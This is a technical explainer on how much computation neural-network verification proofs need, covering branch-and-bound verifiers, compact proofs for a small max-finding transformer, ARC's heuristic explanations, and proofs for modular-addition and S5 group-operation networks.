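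The network and the boxes don't change from row to row, so neither do the activation patterns that the inputs in each box produce. Yet the number of subproblems grows by a factor of 340 in one row and 670 in another. The number of realised patterns cannot explain these differences, but the quality of the bounds can. Looser ranges leave more neurons unstable and also enlarge each unstable neuron's triangle. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so it supports the number of unstable neurons only as part of the explanation.

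Verification time also depends on the solver. On this network, Tjeng and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, 18.9 with the open-source solver Cbc and 35.8 with GLPK. Cbc and GLPK also settled fewer images than Gurobi.

If unstable neurons slow verification, training a network to have fewer of them should speed it up. Tjeng and colleagues suggested doing this by adding a term to the training loss. Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng and two colleagues took up the idea in a 2018 paper on speeding up verification by training networks to have more stable ReLUs.

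Setting small weights to zero, a cruder change, can also speed up verification. In the network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80 per cent of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25 per cent of the second layer's, then rescaled the rest. Mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while test error rose from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent. They expected a speedup because the solver's problem becomes smaller and numerically better behaved, so the result does not isolate the effect of stability.

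### Splitting neurons or inputs

A verifier can also split the box, for example by halving the range of one pixel. Bunel and colleagues compared this with splitting on neurons within the same branch-and-bound scheme. One test used 188 properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The table shows the average time per subproblem for 20 of these properties.

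| Method | What it splits | Seconds per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | The input with the best estimated gain | 1.81 |
| BaB | The input with the widest range | 2.11 |
| reluBaB | The first unstable neuron | 1.69 |
| Reluplex | A neuron whose ReLU it has had to repair often | 0.30 |
| MIPplanet | On/off variables, chosen by Gurobi | 0.017 |
| Planet | A neuron, with no rule for choosing | 0.0015 |

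The first three methods recompute the range of every neuron after each split, which takes about a thousand times as long per subproblem as Planet's approach. The extra time was worthwhile, because BaBSB solved 98.4 per cent of the 188 properties within an hour, while Reluplex, the best of the older methods, solved 79.3 per cent within two. At the average speeds in the table, BaBSB can handle about 2,000 subproblems in an hour and Reluplex 24,000 in two.

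BaBSB visited about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB, which differs from it only in how it chooses the input to split. BaB and reluBaB performed similarly, so whether a method split on inputs or neurons made little difference here. Planet and reluBaB both split on neurons and use the same triangles, but reluBaB, which also recomputes the ranges, did much better.

Results differ for image classifiers because they have many more inputs. Bunel and colleagues tested the methods on two convolutional networks for MNIST, with 1,226 and 4,804 neurons. BaBSB has to estimate the gain for each of the 784 pixels before every split, and it did badly even on easy properties. Recomputing all the ranges also took too long, and reluBaB solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds.

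BaBSR, which splits on neurons and uses looser ranges that take less time to compute, worked best overall. It chooses a neuron by scoring each one, mainly on the height of its triangle, its bias and an estimate of how strongly the final bound depends on it. One backward pass through the network produces all the scores. BaBSR clearly beat MIPplanet on the larger network but fell slightly behind on the hardest properties of the smaller one, where many more splits fit into the time limit. Bunel and colleagues suspect that its scores become unreliable after many splits.

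The scores also fail when neurons in a layer are strongly correlated, because they assume that splitting one neuron leaves the others unchanged. On artificial networks built with such correlations, MIPplanet did best, BaBSR and reluBaB did worst among the methods that split on neurons, and the methods that split inputs did even worse.

Bunel and colleagues also varied the margin by which a property is true or false while keeping the network size fixed. Properties were easy to settle when the margin was large and much harder when it was small, as in the example with 20 pairs of neurons. A count of unstable neurons contains no information about this margin.

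### Verifiers in 2025

Many current verifiers use linear bound propagation instead of solving a full linear program for each subproblem. They pass linear upper and lower bounds back through the network, which graphics processors can do for many subproblems at once. Zhou and colleagues note that existing implementations usually compute the ranges of the hidden neurons once, at the start, because updating them after every split takes too long. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, tightens these ranges with less computation.

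Clipping uses the fact that each split or bound also restricts the inputs. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a split requires their sum to be at most ½, neither input can exceed ½, so the box of possible inputs shrinks to a quarter of its area. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the box this way, then updates the neurons' ranges. "Complete clipping" uses the restriction directly to tighten the range of each selected neuron, which gives better bounds but takes more computation.

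Zhou and colleagues report subproblem counts for three benchmarks with few inputs, where the verifier splits the inputs rather than the neurons. They compare Clip-and-Verify with α,β-CROWN, the verifier they built it into.

| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers (lsnc) | No clipping | 142,293,985 | 115 |
| | Complete clipping | 5,334,421 | 84 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | No clipping | 7,154,387 | 281 |
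| | Relaxed clipping | 3,124,100 | 151 |
| | Complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 169 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | No clipping | 4,440,252 | 1,581 |
| | Relaxed clipping | 2,691,750 | 1,194 |
| | Complete clipping | 2,141,288 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always gives the fewest subproblems, but the time doesn't fall in proportion and can rise. On the controllers, it cut the number of subproblems by 96 per cent but the time by only 27 per cent. On the computer-systems benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems but increased the time by 80 per cent.

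For image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues split on neurons and combined complete clipping with BICCOS, which adds further linear constraints to rule out combinations of neuron states. The last column gives the maximum number of properties that any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | BICCOS alone | With clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 63 | 64 | 72 |
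| cifar100 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Average times for the proved properties ranged from 8 to 46 seconds. Zhou and colleagues also tested a small vision transformer, whose softmax layers are not piecewise linear. Clipping removed nearly 45 per cent of the subproblems for this network and halved the average time from 22 to 11 seconds. The α,β-CROWN verifier, which now includes Clip-and-Verify, won the 2025 Verification of Neural Networks Competition.

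*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) changes only the order in which a verifier visits subproblems. Its tool, Oliva, first explores those that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, because they lie deep in the tree or have very negative bounds. The researchers tested Oliva on 690 problems for five image classifiers with between 512 and 6,756 ReLUs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

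A standard branch and bound with the same bounds solved 276 of these problems, and the two versions of Oliva solved 539 and 510. But a proof has to cover every subproblem regardless of order, so a better order saves time mainly when the theorem is false. Zhang and colleagues confirm that Oliva is particularly efficient on such problems. These results are therefore better evidence about finding counterexamples than about how much computation proofs need.

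More than half of the trees that Zhang and colleagues measured for the standard method had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems, although the networks have at least 512 neurons. The sample leaves out easy problems because they chose box sizes for which the first bound fails. It probably also understates tree sizes for the hardest problems, because the time limit cut off many searches.

### The cost of checking the result

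All the times above measure the search for a proof. A finished proof can leave out the scores used to choose neurons and the failed attempts to find counterexamples. It needs bounds only for the final subproblems, which were not split further. If every split produces two subproblems, a tree with N subproblems in total has (N + 1)/2 final ones.

With linear bound propagation, the record for each final subproblem can be short. Any line y = αx with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so the proof can store one such slope for each unsplit neuron and one multiplier for each split neuron. If all the subproblems share the same neuron ranges, the checker confirms those ranges once and then makes one backward pass for each final subproblem. So

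cost of checking ≈ cost of the ranges + (final subproblems × cost of one pass).

The small convolutional network trained on adversarial examples has 546 neurons that are not provably stable and an average of 750 subproblems per image. A tree with 751 subproblems has 376 final ones, so the proof would store about 205,000 numbers, compared with the network's roughly 166,000 weights and biases. For the image with 50,360 subproblems, the proof would need nearly 14 million numbers. Refuting a theorem takes much less, since the checker only has to run the network on the counterexample.

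The number of final subproblems best predicts how much computation a proof needs, provided that the proofs being compared use the same bounding method and the same network. This number is known only after the search. Before the search, the number of unstable neurons gives a rough forecast, but it ignores the size of their errors and the margin by which the theorem holds. The number of realised patterns does not directly affect the computation needed, because one bound can cover any number of patterns.

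Each tree also covers only one image. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors to settle all 10,000 MNIST test images for the faster small convolutional network. A proof of the network's accuracy under small changes to the images would consist of thousands of separate proofs, and the proof for one handwritten 7 would not shorten the proof for another.

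## A transformer that finds the largest number

The verifiers in the last section run separately on each image. Gross and colleagues instead proved theorems that cover every possible input to a network. They trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and tried 102 proof strategies on each network. Each theorem gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy, which is the fraction of all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences it gets right.

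The networks are transformers, the kind of network used in language models, with only one attention layer. They have no ReLU neurons, so every input has the same empty activation pattern, and the pattern count of one gives no information about the proofs. But we can calculate exactly how many groups of inputs each proof checks.

### How the network works

The network turns each number into a vector with 32 entries. It then gives the four numbers positive weights that add up to 1. Each number contributes to the output in proportion to its weight, and the last number also contributes directly. The output is 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

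If we ignore small effects of position, three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns describe all of this. For the numbers t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄,

score of answer a = w₁C(t₁, a) + … + w₄C(t₄, a) + D(t₄, a),

where the weight wᵢ is proportional to e raised to the power A(t₄, tᵢ). A is the attention table, C the copying table and D the direct table.

In the trained networks, A barely depends on the last number. It rises by about 1.24 when tᵢ rises by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. C gives the highest score to the number being attended to, except for roughly the seven smallest numbers. The entries of D are small, so the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the total, and average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92 per cent.

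### From 16.8 million sequences to 6,301 checks

Brute force checks every sequence, but the "cubic" proof checks only pure sequences. It is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers. A sequence is pure if it contains at most one value besides its largest number and its last number. For example, 5, 9, 40, 12 is not pure, but 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12 are. If the network passes the checks for both of these pure sequences, it must also output 40 for 5, 9, 40, 12.

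To see why, take a wrong answer a and let v(x) = C(x, a) − C(40, a), which measures how much attending to x favours a over the correct answer. Let e(x) be the unscaled weight of x. If the other two positions contribute N to the weighted sum and W to the total weight, attention gives the wrong answer a lead of

(N + e(x)v(x) + e(y)v(y)) / (W + e(x) + e(y)).

With x in both places, the lead is (N/2 + e(x)v(x)) / (W/2 + e(x)), and likewise for y. Adding the two numerators and the two denominators gives the lead for the mixed sequence. A fraction formed this way always lies between the original two, so the mixed sequence cannot be worse than both pure ones. The direct contribution is the same in all three sequences, so it does not affect the comparison. Gross and colleagues extend the argument to positions and show that each check needs to try only two orders of the first three numbers.

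We can count the checks from the algorithm in the paper. Suppose the largest number is m. If the last number is also m, there is one check with no smaller number and 3m checks with one, two or three copies of a smaller number. For each of the m smaller values the last number could take, there is one check with no other smaller number and 2m checks with one or two copies of one. The total for each m is 1 + 4m + 2m² checks, and summing over m from 0 to 63 gives 178,816.

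The "sub-cubic" proofs fix only the largest number, the last number and how many of the four numbers are below the largest, instead of checking each smaller value separately. This leaves at most 6,301 checks. Each check treats the paths through the network separately, using pairs such as the last number and an attended number in A, or an attended number and an answer in C. It then combines the worst result from each path, even if no real sequence produces all of them together.

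This would give a useless bound if a smaller number could be just below the largest, because the smaller number would get nearly a third as much weight as the largest. The proof therefore uses a gap g and counts a sequence as wrong if any smaller number is less than g below the largest. With the same gap everywhere, about (65 − g)⁴ sequences remain, so the bound cannot exceed about 0.94 for g = 2, 0.88 for g = 3 or 0.77 for g = 5.

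In one of the networks, attending to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43, while attending to the largest number typically favours the correct answer by at least 7. Three smaller numbers at gap g can therefore contribute up to 3 × 43/3.4^g towards a wrong answer, which is about 11 for g = 2 and 3 for g = 3. By this rough estimate, a gap of 3 is enough, before the proof allows for any other error.

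### Are these groups features?

If we treat the presence of each number as a feature, a sequence has at most four active features, and there are 679,120 possible sets of active features. The cubic proof uses about a quarter as many checks, even though it also accounts for the last number and repeated numbers.

The proof's checks behave partly like single features. For example, the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12 falls under two checks, one for 5 and one for 9. But the proof needs no error term for interactions, because the fraction argument shows that mixing two numbers does no harm.

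These groups come directly from the input, so nobody had to find them inside the network, as one must with learned features. Every sequence belongs to one group, and "the largest number is 40" is either true or false, with no degrees in between. The network stores 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, so their vectors overlap, as features in superposition do. The three tables already include the effects of that overlap because each entry is the exact result for one pair.

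The networks also contain a direction that measures how large a number is, which is much closer to a learned feature. This direction explains why merging the groups is reasonable, although it doesn't define any of them. Some of the sub-cubic proofs also use it to approximate the attention table.

### Cost and tightness

The table gives the average bound over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues estimated the number of operations by running their code on dummy arrays that record only their shapes, and rounded the result to the nearest power of two. The figures are from the final version of the paper, posted in December 2024, and differ from those in the first version, posted in June.

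| Proof | Checks | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16,777,216 | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 178,816 | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | up to 6,301 | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, approximating A | up to 6,301 | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Sub-cubic, approximating A and D | up to 6,301 | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | up to 6,301 | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, approximating A and D with the crudest error bound for A | up to 6,301 | 2²¹ | 0.283 |
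| Sub-cubic, approximating D with singular values only | up to 6,301 | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

The brute-force figure looks too high. It is about eight million operations per sequence, but the network has only 8,320 weights. Using every weight once for each position would take about 65,000 operations per sequence, or about 2⁴⁰ for all the sequences. That is still about 30,000 times as many operations as the cubic proof needs.

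That saving is much larger than the 94-fold fall in the number of checks. The cubic proof computes the tables once and then looks up their entries, so each check takes only about 190 operations. The sub-cubic proof uses 28 times fewer checks than the cubic proof but only about 16 times fewer operations. By a direct count, multiplying out the three tables takes about 1.3 million of the total of about two million operations, and that number would stay the same however few checks there were.

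When the proof strategy stays the same, the number of checks is a good predictor of how much computation a proof needs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, most of them on longer sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers between 0 and 63, and reused the same proofs. For sequences of length k, the cubic proof needs 1 + km + (k − 2)m² checks for each largest number m.

| Length | Sequences | Cubic checks | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic checks, at most | Sub-cubic operations | Sub-cubic bound |
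|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2²⁴ | 178,816 | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 6,301 | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| 5 | 2³⁰ | 266,176 | 2²⁶ | 0.941 | 8,380 | 2²² | 0.705 |
| 10 | 2⁶⁰ | 702,976 | 2²⁸ | 0.914 | 18,775 | 2²³ | 0.674 |
| 20 | 2¹²⁰ | 1,576,576 | 2²⁹ | 0.884 | 39,565 | 2²⁴ | 0.561 |

The number of sequences grows by a factor of 2⁹⁶, but the computation needed for the cubic proof grows only 16-fold, and the number of operations per check varies by no more than a factor of about two. The remaining networks take ten numbers between 0 and 127 as input. Doubling the range multiplies both the number of cubic checks and the number of operations by about eight. The cubic proofs for the longer sequences each ran in under two minutes, while brute force for length 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

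### The same cost with very different bounds

The sub-cubic proofs all use the same groups and take about the same amount of computation, but their bounds range from 0.702 to almost zero. The lowest bound in the table covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences that repeat one number four times, excluding the small numbers that the network fails to copy.

The averaging step doubles the bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. It can add the separate minima of f and g, but these may occur at different values of y. For example, if f is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 0, and g is −10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 0, the sum is always 0, yet the separate minima add up to −10. The averaging step replaces f with its average over x,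 which depends only on y, and combines that average with g before taking the minimum. It then adds the smallest value of f minus its average. In the example, f equals its average, so the result is exactly 0. The step works well if f depends much more on y than on x. Someone who has studied the network can tell where this is true.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the values it must look up rather than derive from an explanation of the network. Brute force treats the network as an unknown function with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only the three tables and some small position terms, about 2¹⁴ values. Proofs with fewer unexplained values tend to be shorter. But like a count of checks, this measure doesn't reflect how tight a proof's bound is. It is about 2¹³ for both the sub-cubic proof with a bound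 of 0.702 and the one with a bound of 0.283.

The tightness of the bound also depends on the network. The sub-cubic proofs that approximate A assume it is nearly a rank-one table, in which each entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. Among the 151 networks, those that fit this description better tended to have tighter bounds for the same amount of computation. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit explained about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

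### Structureless noise

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices. Multiplying them takes a number of operations proportional to the dimension of the vectors times the square of the range of numbers. A proof can save some of this work by computing the main part of the table exactly and bounding the remainder without multiplying it out. The main part accounts for nearly all of the table, since the table's strongest rank-one component is about 620 times as large as the next.

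After Gross and colleagues removed the main components from each of the four matrices, the remainders looked like random noise, which they call structureless noise. This noise does little harm in the actual network, but a proof has to rule out the possibility that the four remainders reinforce each other.

Each entry in the product of the remainders is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term had size 1 and a random sign, most of the terms would cancel and the total would typically be about 181 in size. A proof that uses only the sizes of the terms has to allow for a total of 32,768.

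The next table shows how much this matters in one of the networks. Each method bounds how much the remainder can change the difference between two attention scores for the same last number. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so the last column gives each error in steps of that size.

| How the proof bounds the remainder | Largest difference | Steps |
|---|---|---|
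| Multiplies all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiplies three and bounds the effect of the fourth | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Multiplies the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Bounds the effect of each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiplies the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

With an error of 14 steps, the proof can't rule out that the network attends as much to a number 14 below the largest as to the largest itself. The gap must then be at least 15, so the earlier formula limits the bound to about 0.37. When Gross and colleagues used this method for A alone, the bound averaged 0.316. An error of 390 steps exceeds the whole range of numbers, so it leaves no useful bound.

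These approximations save little here because the range of 64 is only twice the dimension of 32. They would save more in a language model, whose vocabulary is far larger than the dimension of its vectors. But a larger model also has more layers in which the noise could combine. Gross and colleagues suspect that, in many cases, no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small. They left layers with ReLU neurons for later work.

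### Replacing proof with a heuristic explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the study, drew a stronger conclusion from it. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the study in 2024, ARC argues that provable guarantees are not a workable long-term goal for large networks. A proof must allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact, and it is very hard to rule out some special interaction. Similarly, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect it because the digits show no pattern.

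ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no structure unless someone has pointed it out. For the noise in the attention table, such an explanation would estimate the typical error, in which most terms cancel, instead of the worst case. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote an estimator of this kind for the same networks. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

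The comparison favours the estimator, because an estimate may err in either direction while a proven bound must never be too high. Brute force can check the estimate here, but not for a large model. A heuristic explanation may also need revision. If training had produced a rare failure that depends on several small terms lining up, an estimate that assumes the terms are unrelated would miss it until someone found the pattern. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure would make the conclusions reliable, which is a weaker assurance than a proof gives.

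ARC also proposes "surprise accounting", which measures the length and accuracy of an explanation on one scale. It adds the bits needed to describe the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once we accept it. These two quantities correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. It takes one bit to specify that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE.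 Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. In this example, the best explanation is also a proof, and it uses 23 facts about the circuit's gates instead of 256 runs of the circuit.

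## Networks trained on modular addition and group operations

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU neurons, which are usually the hardest part of a network to cover with a short proof. Gross also worked on two studies of networks with one layer of ReLU neurons, trained on algebra tasks. The proofs in these studies don't divide the inputs by activation pattern or by active-feature set.

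### Numbers as angles

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. Each network is a small transformer whose attention always gives the two numbers equal weight, so the network reduces to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons between linear maps. After training on 80 per cent of the inputs, the networks answered all 3,481 correctly.

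These networks store each number as a position on a few circles. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, adding 1 to a number moves its position by 12/59 of a full turn on the first circle, and by 18/59, 21/59 and 22/59 on the other three. The numerators are the network's four frequencies. If k is the angle of one step on a circle, the number a is at the point (cos ka, sin ka). Fifty-nine steps lead back to the starting point on every circle, as addition modulo 59 requires.

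The network then averages the points for the two numbers a and b. By a standard identity,

½(cos ka + cos kb) = cos(k(a − b)/2) × cos(k(a + b)/2),

and the sines follow the same rule. The average therefore lies in the direction s = k(a + b)/2, or exactly opposite, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre. This direction depends on the sum a + b, but at half the angle the network needs. Earlier researchers had found that the ReLU layer doubles the angle, but they had checked this only by running every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how it does so.

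### Neurons as strips under a curve

Nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, an angle that fixes which direction activates it most. Its output is proportional to ReLU(cos(s + φ)), and its weight on a possible answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The phases are spread around the whole circle, so the sum over the neurons of one frequency approximates the integral

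∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ

over a full turn. Each neuron supplies one strip under the curve. Its phase determines the position and height of the strip, and the size of its weights determines the width.

To evaluate the integral, let θ = s + φ. The range is still a full turn, and the second factor becomes

cos(kc − 2s + 2θ) = cos(kc − 2s) cos 2θ − sin(kc − 2s) sin 2θ.

The last term cancels between θ and −θ, which leaves

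cos(kc − 2s) × ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

If the average lies in the opposite direction, s changes by half a turn and 2s by a full turn, so the result is the same.

This score is highest when c is the correct answer. But at a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 99.4 per cent of the maximum score, and for some pairs of numbers the distance from the centre shrinks to about 0.03. Using several frequencies solves both problems, because the wrong answers that score almost as high and the pairs with small distances differ from one frequency to another.

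### Bounding the error of the strips

Yip and colleagues bound the difference between the strips and the integral. They first write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, so a table can record its effect on the scores. For the other part, apart from the factor of ½, the curve is

h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| cos(kc + 2φ),

and its slope is never steeper than 2. A strip has the correct height at its neuron's phase, so at a distance d from there its height is wrong by at most 2d. If the strip has width w and the phase is in the middle, its area is wrong by at most w²/2. With n equal strips, the total error is at most

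n × (2π/n)²/2 = 2π²/n.

This bound depends on neither the input nor the answer, so it covers every combination at once. For frequency 12, the average spacing of the phases implies about 116 neurons, and the formula gives a bound of 0.17. The integral of h averages about 0.85 in size, so the error would be at most about a fifth of that.

The trained network's strips are uneven, which raises the bound to 0.59. Since h repeats every half turn, Yip and colleagues can lay one half of the circle over the other, which makes the strips narrower and lowers the bound to 0.46. The phases in the output weights are not exactly double those in the input weights, which adds 0.14 to the bound. The total is about 70 per cent of the integral's average size.

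| Frequency | Measured error | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The limits are 11 to 16 times the measured errors. Errors from strips that are too tall partly cancel errors from strips that are too short, but the proof ignores this cancellation and adds up the sizes of all the errors. Gross told AXRP that he and his colleagues know which points on the curve the network uses, but not why those points approximate the integral so well.

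The method also works on many of the other networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's input and output weights have the same main frequency. These networks have 358 frequencies in total, and the measured errors were all below 0.1 for 82 per cent of them. The median bound on the integration error in that group was 0.40, a little under half of 0.85.

Once the checker has the phases and widths, computing the bound takes a number of operations proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, or 512 + 59. The checker must also read the weights to confirm the phases and widths, so Yip and colleagues aim for a total proportional to the number of parameters in the layer plus the number of inputs, about 69,000. Running the layer on every input takes a number of operations proportional to the product of those two numbers, about 228 million. Both figures ignore constant factors.

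But the short proof establishes much less than brute force does. It bounds only the error in each neuron's main frequency, leaving out the biases, the smaller frequencies and the path that bypasses the neurons. The smaller frequencies matter because they strengthen the correct answer for pairs whose average lies near the centre. A limit of 48 to 70 per cent on the error also doesn't show that the correct answer gets the highest score, so the proof gives no figure for accuracy.

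### One check for 14,400 inputs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) prove accuracy bounds in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and addition modulo 59 is one example. Their main example is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the one that has the same effect as doing y and then x, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. They trained 100 networks on this task, each with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

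In the simplest circuit they found, the five objects correspond to five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The circuit's neurons share a direction, and measuring along it gives each point a height H. There is one neuron for each ordered pair of points (i, j), including pairs with i = j, so there are 25. Neuron (i, j) computes

ReLU(H(the point that x moves to i) − H(the point to which y moves j)).

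Changing x or y reorders the same 25 outputs. The output weights that Wu and colleagues give imply that the score for an answer z is a constant minus the outputs of the five neurons for which z moves j to i. If z is correct, the two heights are equal in all five neurons, so each outputs zero. If z is wrong and the heights all differ, at least one of the five neurons compares a higher point with a lower one, which reduces the score. The correct answer therefore always has the highest score.

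Every input produces the same 120 scores, in a different order. A checker can therefore run the idealised network once, measure how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest, and conclude that the margin is the same on the other 14,399 inputs. The networks acquire this symmetry in training rather than from their architecture.

A trained network has the symmetry only approximately. The checker builds an idealised version from a description supplied with the proof, then computes for each input a limit on how much the two networks' scores can differ. If the correct answer's lead in the idealised network exceeds that limit, the trained network must also be correct on that input. The proven accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test.

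This second step still goes through every input to compare the neurons' outputs in the two networks, but it doesn't compute 120 scores for each input. With m neurons and G rearrangements, the work grows as mG² instead of mG³, or about 1.8 million compared with 221 million for S₅. The measured time fell by much less, from 2.20 seconds to 0.75, so constant factors must account for much of the time at this size. Wu and colleagues also give a looser limit that treats x and y separately. The work to compute it grows only as mG, because it doesn't go through every pair of x and y.

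### Networks on which the proof failed

The bound was close to 100 per cent for roughly half of the networks and zero for the rest. It was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks and averaged 50.4 per cent. Brute force gave an average accuracy of 100 per cent, so the bounds of zero are failures of the proof.

Wu and colleagues identified 45 networks that do not fit their description. In some, the neurons in a circuit do not share one direction. In others, some pairs of points have no neuron, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with something like the integral in modular addition. The remaining 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7 per cent. This accounts for all of the overall average, so the other 45 must all have had bounds of about zero.

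They also tried two other groups and obtained useful bounds for some networks. The description failed to fit 48 per cent of the networks for S₄, the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects, and 78 per cent of those for A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects.

An earlier explanation by Dashiell Stander and colleagues offers another way to merge cases. They observed that each neuron responds nearly the same way to whole blocks of rearrangements, so a proof could check one member of each block. Wu and colleagues turned this into a proof, and the computation it requires also grows as mG², but its bound was zero for every network. The explanation doesn't specify how the neurons combine, so the proof must allow for the worst combination.

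### Patterns and features beside the cost

Neither paper counts activation patterns, but we can calculate the number for the idealised networks. If each neuron in the modular-addition network responded to only one frequency and had no bias, whether it was active would depend only on the direction of the average on its circle. The correct answer determines this direction up to half a turn, which leaves two possibilities on each of the four circles and at most 59 × 2⁴ = 944 patterns. Checking the pairs of numbers shows that all sixteen combinations occur for these frequencies, so the count is exactly 944 unless the phases leave large gaps. In the trained network, biases and smaller frequencies could produce more patterns, up to a limit of 1,770, because swapping the two numbers doesn't change the pattern.

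In the S₅ circuit, every input has its own activation pattern if the five heights are all different. For a given i, the number of active neurons (i, j) gives the height rank of the point that x moves to i, and together these ranks determine x. The numbers of active neurons for each j determine y in the same way.

We can also treat each frequency as a feature, although it occupies a plane rather than a single direction. Because 59 is odd, the average is never exactly at the centre, so all four frequencies are present for every input and there is only one active-feature set. S₅ also has only one if each circuit counts as a feature.

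| | Addition modulo 59 | S₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3,481 | 14,400 |
| Activation patterns, idealised | 944 | 14,400 |
| Active-feature sets | 1 | 1 |
| Scale of the short proof | 69,000 | 1.8 million |
| Scale of brute force | 228 million | 221 million |
| What the short proof bounds | Error in part of the scores | Accuracy |

Splitting the S₅ proof by activation pattern would save nothing over brute force, yet one run of the idealised network covers all 14,400 patterns. There is only one active-feature set, which is a closer match to that single run. The number of feature sets does not indicate how much work the rest of the proof takes, which depends on the number of weights in one network and on the numbers of neurons and inputs in the other.

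### Symmetry in language

Gross hopes that similar symmetries will shorten proofs about language models. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that a network trained on group operations has plenty of symmetry to exploit because group theory is the study of symmetry, and that language modelling does not look like that kind of task.

Gross replied that the symmetry in these networks consists of simpler parts: some differences between inputs do not matter, and the things that do matter behave alike. In modular addition, for example, the substitution θ = s + φ moves everything that depends on the input or the answer outside the integral. The same integral remains in every case, and the proof mainly needs to show that it is positive. In language, he expects networks to treat synonyms or two capitalisations of the same word alike, so a proof could merge the corresponding inputs.

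Any network that generalises probably merges some cases, but generalisation alone doesn't show how much merging occurs. Gross said that a network treats two capitalisations of a word the same "in almost all cases", but a proof also has to cover the exceptions, such as "Polish" and "polish", which have different meanings. The proof would need to separate such words or accept a larger error. Gross guessed that most existing explanations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would completely destroy the bound.

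The number of cases that symmetry saves also depends on which inputs the theorem covers. If each of 100 words in a text has one interchangeable alternative, there are 2¹⁰⁰ versions of the text, and a theorem about all possible texts could treat them as one case. A theorem about a fixed dataset would save almost no cases this way, because the dataset is unlikely to contain even two of those versions. The S₅ theorem covers every pair of rearrangements, so it benefits fully from the symmetry.

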